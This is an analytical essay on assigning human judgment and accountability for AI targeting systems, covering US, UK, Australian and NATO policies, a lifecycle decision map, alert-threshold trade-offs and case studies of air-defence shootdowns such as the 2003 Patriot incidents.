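5. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials check again. This time they need evidence. Interfaces, doctrine and training must "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment, tests must have taken place under realistic conditions, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves.

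The service has to repeat the approval process if it later changes the weapon's algorithms, mission, environment or targets so much that the original approval no longer covers it.

Four categories are exempt from senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons. The second is operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. The third is similar and covers the defence of deployed drones and other uncrewed craft. The fourth is non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming. The second exemption makes sense for a gun that shoots down rockets, because the threat leaves no time and the target is an object.

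The weak point is the initial classification, because the service that wants the weapon decides how to classify it, and a service in a hurry has an obvious reason to call its weapon semi-autonomous. Acquisition rules must require someone to document why an exemption applies, but the working group advises on this only when asked.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The waiver doesn't cover the basic design standard or the interface rule. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

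Everyone in this process works for the US government, and nearly all work for the Pentagon. Congress has since added some outside scrutiny. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress of changes to the directive within 30 days, report annually on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and disclose any waiver.

### Software that only recommends

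The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not require anyone to make the ranked list in the opening example readily understandable, or to certify that the officer has the training to assess it.

Whether the definition of semi-autonomous weapons covers a piece of targeting software depends on whether engineers have built it into a weapon system. The definition includes weapon systems that cue potential targets to an operator or prioritize selected targets. Software that highlights a tank in a gunner's sight is therefore probably covered, while a program that ranks tanks for a staff officer at headquarters is not, even if both use the same model.

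CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself be treated as a weapon system. This would only partly close the gap. The rules on interfaces and training would apply to the software, which would be a considerable improvement. But because an officer still selects each target from the list, the software would presumably count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from the senior review.

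For now, the main public American text covering such software is the set of five ethical principles that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. They apply to all the department's AI, and the directive reprints them.

- *Responsible*: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
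- *Traceable*: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods and data are open to audit.
- *Reliable*: each capability has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests it within them.
- *Governable*: people can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The first principle applies to everyone in the department, so it does not specify what any particular person must decide. The fourth is the most useful to an officer with a target list, because if the software's documented uses do not include ranking buildings in a city, the officer has a definite reason to send the list back.

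In 2022 the Pentagon published a Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which was meant to turn the principles into tasks for particular offices. The directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with both the principles and the strategy. It also instructs the under secretary for research and the chief digital and AI officer to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing them, which implies that the principles are not concrete and testable themselves. Unlike the REAIM texts, the directive specifies which officials are responsible for this work.

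### NATO and Britain

NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, quotes them as calling for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and adding that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The first phrase repeats the American principle of 2020 almost word for word. The second is firmly worded but does not specify which post holds the responsibility. NATO would struggle to name the responsible officer itself, because each of its 32 member countries has its own chain of command. It could require each member to name one, but the quoted passages do not include such a requirement.

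The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The ministry says supervision would get in the way if, for example, a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles had to open fire faster than any person could react.

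In the same policy, Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. "Fully autonomous" here seems to mean lacking context-appropriate human involvement, which would make the pledge less strict than it sounds next to the American position. A weapon that chose its own targets within limits set by a commander could therefore count as autonomous under the American definition but not as fully autonomous under the British one. The pledge does not apply to a weapon if the ministry decides that the human involvement in it is appropriate.

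A more demanding sentence in the policy's ethical principles states that the designated duty holder, the person who answers for risks to life, should not accept responsibility for a system unless satisfied that they can "exercise control commensurate with the various risks". This gives a particular person grounds to refuse that responsibility, which few of the other texts do.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, turns the policy into instructions. It uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for good practice. It also covers decision-support tools, such as software that develops courses of action, so unlike the American directive, it applies to the ranked list.

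JSP 936 assigns many duties to named posts. Each major organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that its projects have proper ethical assurance. The organisation's board must send an annual statement of that assurance to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. A project's ethical risk rating determines who approves it. The organisation approves projects with minor or moderate risks, a defence-level body approves those with major risks, and the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers approve those with severe or critical risks.

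Under the instructions on human and machine roles, staff must analyse how a system allocates functions between people and AI, partly to make sure that there is "no accountability gap". For every agreed context of use, they must also state where humans are involved and who is ultimately responsible, and re-examine this if the context changes. A team that followed these instructions for the target list would have to write down what the software, the analyst and the officer each do.

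The instruction most relevant to automation bias is weaker. Where AI gives an operator advice, staff "should" identify alternative sources of information, so that they understand how far the AI influences the operator's decision. An officer may therefore get only the ranked list without anyone having broken a rule.

The cover note to JSP 936 describes it as "the aiming point or ideal end state" and allows organisations that fall short to plan a route to compliance. The second part, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to a page produced with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory. Outsiders can therefore see who must approve a severe risk, but not how the ministry decides that a risk is severe.

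### Australia and China

Australia's rules focus on who is accountable at each stage of an AI capability's life. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires every capability to have an Accountable Officer for its current stage. When the capability moves from purchase into service, the role passes to another official, and staff must document the transfer. An Accountable Officer can delegate tasks but remains accountable.

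The Accountable Officer must also ensure "an appropriate control model", which describes how users and the system interact and how people keep control during operations. The policy covers all AI, including the target list. But its examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who would not normally be present when someone approves a strike.

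The article in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94 and 90 seconds to decide. The commander spends 30 of those seconds asking the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. The article's criticism is that the 2026 policy supplies principles but no operational standard, so Australian commanders end up with whatever standard the ally has built into the tool. The example does not show how often this happens, but any country that uses a partner's software would face the same problem.

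China has not published a comparable assignment of duties to officials. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, Chinese diplomats described the weapons that concerned them as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in effect, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these traits to count, one that can be switched off is excluded. China later went much further and called for human control at all times.

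### One munition under three standards

A single case makes the differences easier to see. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into the target and explodes. Suppose that a commander authorises one to search a five-by-five-kilometre area for 30 minutes, and that it will attack without further approval from the operator who launched it.

In the American system, a munition's category depends on the operator's instruction. If the operator has selected a column of six tanks filmed by a reconnaissance drone, the munition is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the operator instructs it to attack any tank of a certain model, the munition is autonomous and needs both approvals, because none of the exemptions covers such an attack.

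The British rules don't depend on this distinction. Most of the proposals for meaningful human control that DiNapoli compared require some ability to intervene, and the Red Cross has also recommended limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of use. The table shows what each standard would require on that basis.

| Standard | Commander before release | Operator during the 30 minutes |
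|---|---|---|
| US: appropriate levels of human judgment | Decide to use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law; set an intended area and time | No duty to watch or approve; respond if the weapon asks for input |
| UK: context-appropriate human involvement | Set limits that suit the setting, within a context of use that staff have already analysed | Supervise if the context calls for it; otherwise the limits may be enough |
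| Meaningful human control, in most versions | Choose an area and time small enough to foresee what the weapon will meet | Follow the search and be able to call off an attack |

Under all three standards, the commander should set limits. They differ mainly over whether the operator must keep watching the screen. The American standard does not require this and the British one may not, but most versions of meaningful human control do. The requirement affects the weapon's design, because an operator can intervene only through a working radio link. The US "governable" principle also calls for some way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, though an automatic cut-off might satisfy it.

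Requiring a communications link has a military disadvantage. The Congressional Research Service notes that people expect autonomous weapons to be useful precisely where communications are poor or the enemy is jamming them. Under most versions of meaningful human control, a munition that lost its link would have to stop attacking.

In return, the link helps keep the commander's knowledge from going out of date. In an empty desert, what the commander knew at the start will probably still be true half an hour later, but near a main road, a bus could drive into the area in the twenty-fifth minute. A British commander might also have to supervise more closely near the road because the context is different. The American text requires reviewers to consider risks to non-targets when they approve the design, and relies on the commander's care for the rest.

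Just Security describes a harder version of the case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The operator selected a formation that no longer exists, so it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one. On a cautious reading, the attack no longer matches what the operator intended, and the weapon must break off or ask the operator. But the directive does not settle the point, and a commander under pressure could easily argue that the swarm is still attacking the same tanks.

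### Whether the vagueness is justified

American officials say they left their standard open on purpose. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and said there is no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". Just Security reports a similar American statement at the UN in 2016. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) makes the same case, saying that a battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might warrant more autonomy than "a complex urban environment".

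These examples show convincingly that the right answer varies, but not that the answers can't be written down. The ministry's own examples are the start of a list of answers.

The article in The Cove suggests that Defence draw up a matrix organised by the phase of targeting, the tempo, and the AI's role, which could range from supporting a decision to recommending or executing one. Each cell would contain a procedural standard, and the matrix could be classified if necessary. Commanders would need discretion in situations that fit no cell, as they do under most military rules.

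The British government had another reason for avoiding precision. The Lords committee had asked it to define fully and partially autonomous weapons, and saw "no good reason" why Britain could not do so, as other states had. The UK Ministry of Defence refused, largely because participants in the international debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban. It feared that a ban could cover even weapons whose controls prevented them from acting autonomously. This may be a sound negotiating position, but it has little to do with context, and it leaves undefined the weapons that Britain has pledged not to build.

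The main objection to such standards is that nobody can fail them. Most people would say that a single order involves too little human judgment if it sends a munition to roam a whole province for a week and attack anything that looks like a military truck. Under the directive, the three reviewing officials could agree, but the word "appropriate" would not oblige them to. Even the rule on time and area would not stop the munition if the commander intended it to operate across the province for a week.

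The weapon could still fail the directive on other grounds. Its operators might not understand the display, its testers might not have used realistic conditions, or it might be unable to tell a military truck from a civilian one, in which case the law of war would forbid its use. A weapon probably wouldn't fail because of the directive's central standard, so most of the guidance comes from the specific rules around that standard.

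The law often works with vague standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, which is no more precise than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but they mostly know what it means because courts have publicly applied it to many accidents. The Pentagon's reviewers might build up a similar body of decisions, but the directive does not require them to publish any, so an engineer starting a project has no precedents to consult.

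Some officials want vague rules that leave room to develop autonomous weapons, but vagueness can also discourage their colleagues from developing them. According to Lawfare, the scope of the senior review was so unclear before the 2023 revision that some defence leaders treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems.

A flexible standard is defensible if someone must decide in writing, before use, what it means for each system and setting, and someone else can check that decision. JSP 936 comes closest to meeting this test, since it requires a statement of human involvement for every agreed context. The Australian policy requires officials to pass on the limits of the control model at each handover. The American directive requires a demonstration before fielding, but only for weapons that go through the senior review. Even a good written statement is of little use if it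 stays in a project file and the officer with 90 seconds to decide has never seen it.

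## Dividing decisions and responsibility across the life of a system

A government needs a list of decisions before it can specify who makes each one. People make many of the decisions about targeting software years before an officer uses it, and each one leaves fewer options for those who come later. A good starting point is IEEE SA's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), a white paper from a research group at the standards association of the IEEE, a large engineering institute. Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, call it the most comprehensive framework of its kind for military systems, though they helped write it.

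The group divides a system's life cycle into nine stages: before development; research and development; procurement; testing and evaluation; education and training; political and strategic considerations; operational command; tactical use; and review, reuse or retirement. The AutoPractices Project assigned 54 recommended practices to these stages and noted which people each stage mainly concerns.

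### What people decide at each stage

Suppose an army wants software that finds rocket launchers in drone footage and alerts an officer, who decides whether to nominate each one as a target.

Before development, political leaders and senior officers decide what the software is for. If they ask for software that finds launchers in open country, the developers will collect images of open country, and a commander who later wants to search a city will have a tool that was not designed for that. The AutoPractices Project places 11 of its 54 practices at this stage, more than at any other. They include deciding how much risk is acceptable, whether routine use would erode people's skills, and how people will be able to intervene, for example through an override or a limit on the speed of decisions. Such a limit is hard to add later if the leaders justified the project by promising faster strikes.

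Designers and developers then choose the training data. If their images contain no cement lorries, the model may mistake one for a launcher, and the officer will see only an alert. The project calls on organisations to record who selected, labelled and evaluated the data. Conn and Bode point out that AI developers in research or commercial companies may not expect their programs to end up in a weapon.

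Procurement officials decide what the army can do with the software after buying it. One participant in the AutoPractices research, whom Nadibaidze quotes anonymously, suggested contract clauses that would let users demand changes at no extra cost if "concept drift" weakened human control. Concept drift happens when the world no longer resembles the training data, for example because the enemy has started disguising its launchers. Without such a clause, an army would have to pay for the change, wait for it or keep using software that was getting worse.

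Testers decide whether the software is good enough and for which uses. They include engineers and legal and ethical advisers. A narrow approval, such as one for open country in daylight, gives a commander grounds to refuse other missions. The AutoPractices Project advises governments to run their own tests instead of relying on results from suppliers or allies, and to keep open the option of not fielding the system. Testers have a lot of discretion because there were no common standards for testing military AI when Conn and Bode wrote in 2025.

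At the fifth stage, the people in charge of training decide who is qualified to use the software. In 2025, the Pentagon adopted a standard for Human Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that rates how ready a technology is for people to use. It parallels an older NASA scale for the maturity of the technology itself. A project with working software can therefore still be unready for the next stage.

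Political leaders are involved again at the sixth stage, when they decide whether the software suits a particular conflict and whether it might cause escalation. Operational commanders then decide which unit will use it, where and at what pace. Finally, the officer accepts or rejects each alert.

The AutoPractices Project merges operational command and tactical use into one set of practices because they overlap. The merger is convenient for a toolkit but doesn't help divide decisions. A commander who demands a hundred targets a day makes a very different decision from the officer who must clear them. One participant recommended "tactical patience", meaning a slower tempo, which a commander can order but an officer with a queue of alerts usually can't.

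After use, a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts should compare the results with the original risk assessment and decide whether to keep, update, pause or retire the software. Any major update should be followed by new tests, so the last stage often leads back to the fourth.

The stages don't always come in this order, and the IEEE group lists five activities that continue throughout: evaluating legal and ethical concerns, passing on responsibility and knowledge, training, testing and monitoring, and assessing risk. These activities matter most for software that changes during use. In a scenario that the AutoPractices team gave its workshops, a swarm of underwater drones asks an operator about an object it cannot identify. The designers must decide whether the operator can tell the swarm to treat such objects as harmless from then on, or whether that change must be tested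 first. If the operator can make the change alone, one decision in the field affects what every later operator sees.

### Where the 54 practices come from

The AutoPractices team gathered its practices from the toolkit's 49 contributors. From October 2024 to March 2025, participants could fill in an online survey of optional, open-ended questions. The researchers also held interviews, adapting the questions to each person. They then sorted the answers into eight themes, which Nadibaidze set out in the project's *Map of Practices*. The team discussed a draft of the map at two workshops in May and June 2025, and the 21 people who had attended commented on the draft toolkit.

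This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it cannot show which of them work, because nobody tested whether officers make better decisions when an organisation follows a given practice. The survey also asked how people *should* exercise agency and gave respondents the project's definition of it, so it was unlikely to find anyone who thought the whole approach was mistaken.

The published material doesn't show how many participants proposed or supported each practice, so it is hard to assess the project's statement that their conclusions "indicate a consensus". The team also withheld the number of participants from each profession because people might not have agreed with its categories. That was considerate, but it means readers can't tell how many of the 49 had ever worked on a target list.

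Before collecting answers, the team drew up nine preliminary themes from existing research. Several of them, such as training, testing and accountability, reappear among the final eight, though the researchers say the early themes did not dictate the analysis. The overlap may reflect real agreement among experts, or the participants may have read the same research as the team.

Some of the practices are also as vague as the principles they are meant to make practical. For example, the toolkit recommends "appropriate levels of documentation" and leaves each organisation to decide what is appropriate for its systems and resources. The project labels 42 of its 54 practices as helping people to understand a system and 41 as helping them to deliberate, but only 27 as helping them to affect its use. The REAIM states also neglected this part of human agency, the power to act, in 2026.

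Related work by the same researchers supports the emphasis on early stages. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) identifies twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns across the life cycle. It concludes that a military must secure human agency from before development through to the review after use, rather than only at the end of the targeting process.

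*The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)* (Bode, 2026) sets out two of the project's proposals for deployment and use, which Bode presented to UN delegates in June. The first is to connect users with the people who worked on earlier stages and to give users ways to contest the software's output, such as checking it against other intelligence. Bode adds that this depends on the organisation being open to feedback. The second is to keep consistent records that pass knowledge, concerns and risks along the chain of command.

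An officer with half a minute to assess an alert cannot call the developer, so contesting an output would have to happen in two stages. The officer needs a quick way to reject the alert and flag it as doubtful, and someone else needs the time and authority to review flagged alerts later and change the software. Without that review, the same false alert, such as one for a cement lorry, could recur every day until a tired colleague approves it.

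### How an alert threshold shapes the officer's decision

Software of this kind usually gives each object a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Suppose it scans 10,000 objects, 100 of which are valid targets, in this case real launchers. The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual system.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
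| False-alarm rate among the 9,900 other objects | 2% | 0.2% |
| False alerts | 198 | About 20 |
| Total alerts | 288 | About 90 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 31% | 78% |
| Time per alert if one officer has three hours | About 38 seconds | 2 minutes |

With a false-alarm rate of 2% and 99 other objects for every launcher, false alerts outnumber correct ones by more than two to one.

Neither setting is obviously wrong. The looser threshold finds 20 more launchers than the stricter one but adds 178 false alerts. A missed launcher may kill soldiers or the residents of a city, while a false alert may lead to the death of a lorry driver. Choosing between the thresholds is a moral and military decision, even if it appears in the software as a number between 0 and 1.

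Which setting is better depends partly on the officer checking the alerts. An officer who catches nine in ten of the false alerts at the looser setting will let about 20 through, as many as the stricter setting would produce with nobody checking. If that officer also recognises the real launchers, the looser setting finds 90 of them instead of 70, with the same number of false alerts getting through. A loose threshold is therefore defensible when officers have the time and evidence to check each alert properly, which they probably don't when they have 38 seconds for each.

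The reliability of alerts also depends on where the system is used. If the unit moves to a quieter area with only 10 launchers among 10,000 objects, the looser setting will find about nine of them and still raise about 200 false alerts, so only 4% of the alerts will be right. The commander's decision to move the unit therefore makes each alert less reliable, even though the software hasn't changed.

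Whoever sets the threshold shapes the officer's decision before the officer sees anything. Yet none of the 54 AutoPractices practices is specifically about choosing it. The closest ones concern accepting risk before development and using precise metrics in testing. Without a rule, the threshold could stay at the supplier's default or at whatever value a staff member chose on the first day.

### Who answers for a mistaken strike

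Suppose the officer approves a false alert and the resulting strike kills the driver of a cement lorry. Conn and Bode would ask what happens when a person permits the use of a system that then harms civilians, and who was responsible at each earlier stage. They think that asking what happens when an AI system misidentifies a target makes it look as if the system made the decision.

They distinguish responsibility from accountability, although diplomats often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility is legal and covers both a state's wrongful acts and an individual's war crimes. Accountability means that officials must answer for what they did and that there is recourse if they failed in their obligations. For example, an official can be accountable for a bad purchase even if it was not a crime.

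Military law already has a doctrine, command responsibility, for holding people above the officer responsible. Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits this case badly because it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and an officer who honestly mistook the lorry for a launcher probably hasn't committed one either.

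The commander may still be responsible for their own conduct, such as ordering the unit to use software that they knew to be unreliable in that area. According to Just Security, commanders' duties before and during use are to train units on new systems, oversee updates and testing, set limits on the mission and, if necessary, seek a legal review of a system that has changed substantially. These duties give a court or a superior something definite to check. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose that armed forces aim for human command instead of human control, which they think falls short in military settings. Human command suits the commander's role better, but the officer who approves the alert still needs some control over it.

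The argument that there is a responsibility gap works by elimination. The developer could not foresee this mistake, because the model learned its behaviour from data. The commander relied on software that had passed its tests, and the officer had 38 seconds and no way of knowing why the alert had appeared. The software can't bear guilt or serve a sentence. So nobody can fairly be blamed for the death, although somebody would have been at fault if a person had picked out the lorry.

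One reply is that the software never acted alone. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* quotes the US Defense Science Board, which wrote in a 2012 report that there are no fully autonomous systems "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". On this view, machines work under human supervision, much as employees work within a company, so responsibility lies with the people who direct the joint work. This explains why some human should answer for the lorry, but it doesn't identify which person should.

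Conn and Bode argue that AI systems are most autonomous during use, so people have the most control over them at earlier stages, when they can still change the data, design or tests. Anyone whose decision at any stage contributed to harm "could and possibly should" therefore be accountable for it, though they accept that this may require new law.

Foresight is the proposal's hardest problem. A developer who chose images of open country to train the software could not have known that a commander would use it over a town three years later, and few courts would convict someone on such a remote link. The proposal therefore works better for accountability than for criminal guilt. It also works better when the developer wrote down the limits of the data, because anyone who ignored the warning can't claim they didn't know.

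Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* gives a reason not to shift too much attention to the early stages. It argues that the main difficulty with decision-support systems lies less in design or initial assessment than in how people use them within the targeting cycle, where the systems' speed and volume complicate compliance with the law. The threshold example shows that both early and later decisions matter. An early decision set the ratio of false alerts, but whoever organised the shift set the three-hour limit, which left 38 seconds for each alert.

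A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever individual was at fault, so it can owe the driver's family compensation even if no court convicts anyone. This makes the gap in responsibility narrower than the argument by elimination suggests. What remains is often a lack of individual criminal guilt, and it may be right that nobody is guilty of a crime after an honest mistake. It would be much worse if nobody had to explain the mistake or prevent the next one.

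### Many contributors and the nearest operator

Sometimes several people act badly, but each only slightly. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. For example, the supplier might pick a loose default threshold, a tester might note the number of false alerts but pass the system, a staff officer might cut the time allowed for each alert, and the officer on duty might stop opening the original footage. Each could plausibly say that the lorry would have been safe if the others had done their jobs.

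*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) studies the people who fit AI into an organisation's existing systems and procedures, and who have to translate between developers and users. When something fails, others tend to blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook these integrators. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but a targeting unit also needs integrators to connect the software to the target list and explain the software's limits.

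Integrators may have responsibility without much power. Senior users can overrule them and can dismiss those who are outside consultants. A record of who made a decision should therefore include any advice the decision-maker rejected. Otherwise the record won't distinguish an integrator who warned against the loose threshold from one who recommended it.

When responsibility is this hard to divide, the person closest to the event is convenient to blame and can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and those who built and bought it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

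Frameworks can encourage this by describing only one person. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* criticises a proposal for autonomous weapons for including no human agent other than the operator.

To decide whether it is reasonable to blame an operator, Conn and Bode suggest asking whether the operator had enough training on the interface, received information in a form and at a speed they could handle, and understood the system's limitations. If the answers are no, it may be unreasonable to hold the operator or even the commander accountable, and the inquiry should turn to earlier decisions.

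Operators can be fully responsible for a strike even when people who worked on the system earlier also made mistakes, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it. If footage plainly showed children around a lorry and an officer looked at it before approving the strike, the officer is fully responsible, and the supplier's poor choice of data for the system is a separate failure.

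### Records that show who contributed what

An investigator needs good records to make these distinctions. In the lorry case, the alert and the officer's approval would show very little. The investigator would also need the software version, the threshold at the time and who had set it, everything on the officer's screen, and how long the officer spent on the alert. Orders about the pace of work would show whether the officer could have taken longer. The test report and training records would show what the officer and the commander should have known.

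Each of these could change the conclusion. If someone loosened the threshold the evening before, that person should have to explain why. If the officer had two minutes and used only five seconds, the officer should have to explain that. If the testers found that the software confused lorries with launchers but nobody told the unit, the failure lies in the handover between the fourth stage and the seventh.

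The log should include rejected alerts as well as mistaken strikes, because an officer who approved all 288 alerts was probably not judging them, while one who approved 95 and got five wrong probably was. Ideally it would also include a sample of objects that scored below the threshold, so that reviewers could find launchers the software missed.

The AutoPractices Project recommends something like the "black boxes" of civil aviation, possibly network connections that send data to remote storage. They would collect data on malfunctions and accidents, and could document what happened from the viewpoint of the people involved, not necessarily in technical terms. The project also recommends that reviewers be able to trace where data came from, and that higher-risk systems have stricter documentation. It acknowledges that this requires AI whose reasoning people can interpret. Without such AI,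 a log can still record inputs and outputs, but not why the software produced those outputs.

In another choice from the underwater drone scenario, developers can document every design decision and require sign-offs at each handover, which slows the project significantly, or let team leaders decide how much detail to record, which is faster. A compromise would be to require sign-offs only for decisions that limit what later users can do, such as the choice of data, the approved uses and the threshold.

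Records can also discourage the honesty they depend on. One participant quoted by Nadibaidze wanted people to report mistakes "without restraint", but an officer who expects to be prosecuted has good reason to hold back. Another participant warned against extensive surveillance and preferred a team built on trust. Civil aviation handles this conflict by separating safety investigations, which look for causes, from proceedings that assign blame. Armed forces could do the same, though a victim's family might reasonably object if safety investigators withheld evidence of a crime.

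The records are also much less useful to investigators if the supplier keeps them or the unit under investigation can edit them. For secret operations, the investigators could be people who have security clearance but are outside the chain of command that ordered the strike.

### A decision map for target-recommendation software

The map below applies all this to the launcher software. The holders are suggestions, and a real map would give names and posts. "Partly" in the last column means that at least one of the American, British, Australian or international texts discussed earlier covers some of the decision, though the same text may not apply everywhere.

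| Stage and decision | Who should hold it | Record to keep | Do existing frameworks fill this entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development: which uses and how many errors to accept | Minister or senior official | Signed list of uses, limits and accepted error rates | Partly: UK approval depends on ethical risk; US principles require defined uses |
| Development: which data to train on | Named lead developer | Sources, labellers and known gaps | Partly: US principles call for auditable data but name no developer |
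| Procurement: what rights to inspect and change the software | Procurement official | Contract and any advice rejected | Partly: Australia requires an Accountable Officer for each stage |
| Testing: which uses to approve | Head of testing, independent of the project | Error rates by threshold and setting | Partly: REAIM ties tests to defined uses but names no tester |
| Testing and command: which alert threshold to use | Commander, within limits set by the testers | Every setting, with name, time and reason | No |
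| Training: who may use the software | Head of training | Each user's training and results | Partly: REAIM calls for training before use but names no certifier |
| Political decision: whether to use it in this conflict | Minister and senior commander | Decision, legal advice and conditions | Partly: the Political Declaration has senior officials oversee deployment |
| Operational command: where to use it and at what pace | Operational commander | Orders on area, tempo and minimum time per alert | Partly: UK rules require a responsible person for each context; no minimum time |
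| Tactical use: whether to accept an alert | Officer on duty | Screen contents, time spent, other evidence and reason | Partly: US principles keep people responsible; no stated right to more time or evidence |
| Review: whether to keep, update, pause or retire it | Accountable Officer, with an outside panel | Outcomes, rejected alerts, incidents and new tests | Partly: Australia names the officer; REAIM states need only consider after-action reviews |

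## Designing, testing and training so that the operator can judge

The decision map leaves the officer on duty with one decision, whether to accept an alert. An officer who is exhausted, has only eight seconds or has never seen the software fail can't really make that decision, even if the rules assign it to them. Most of these conditions depend on work that engineers, testers and trainers do long before the officer's shift. The US Army got them wrong with the Patriot, a missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and its mistakes are well documented.

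### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on more than 35 years of contact with the Patriot missile system, much of it as an Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting missiles at the edge of space in a nuclear war. The Patriot works lower down, where it is easier to mistake one object for another, and the Army's original guidance was not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, the Army was so confident in the system that it reduced its crews' training and experience.

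In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system for recognising friendly aircraft got no reply from the jet. According to Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, the crew had about a minute to decide. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those that Iraq was known to have.

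Commanders wanted another check before any further shots, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. A missile launched, its seeker found no ballistic missile, and it hit a US Navy F-18.

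The two shootdowns, out of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, killed three aircrew. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A warrant officer from the investigating team later said that Hawley's 1992 paper on the risks of automating air defence had predicted everything that happened.

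### What an operator's judgment depends on

An operator's workload can be too low as well as too high. After the shootdowns, the general commanding the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can watch an uneventful screen well for that long. An officer who has to clear 288 alerts in three hours, by contrast, will be tempted to check only what is quickest to check.

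An operator can have too little time to judge even a single alert. In January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts report that the crew had about ten seconds to interpret the data and could not reach their superiors. The short range of the Tor's radar was one reason they had so little time, so the system's designers had already limited the crew's decision.

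A few more seconds would have helped the Tor crew little without a picture of the air traffic around them. Researchers call this situation awareness, which means noticing what is nearby, understanding it and anticipating what it will do next. The Buk launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, was apparently operating without its usual command vehicle and large radar. Its crew probably knew little more than the target's height and speed. Even crews with good data can lose track of the situation when they only monitor a task.

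An interface can fail to show people what their own actions will do. The tactical director either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. American rules now require weapon interfaces to show which actions the system performs, but the person giving the order also has to see the display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study of aircraft that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

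The Patriot crews trusted their system too much, but operators can also trust a system too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct readings from their Aegis combat system and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts quote, found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and that the crew had to make that judgment, although some accounts say Aegis had identified the plane as an airliner. An operator therefore needs to know what the system can determine, as well as how often it is right.

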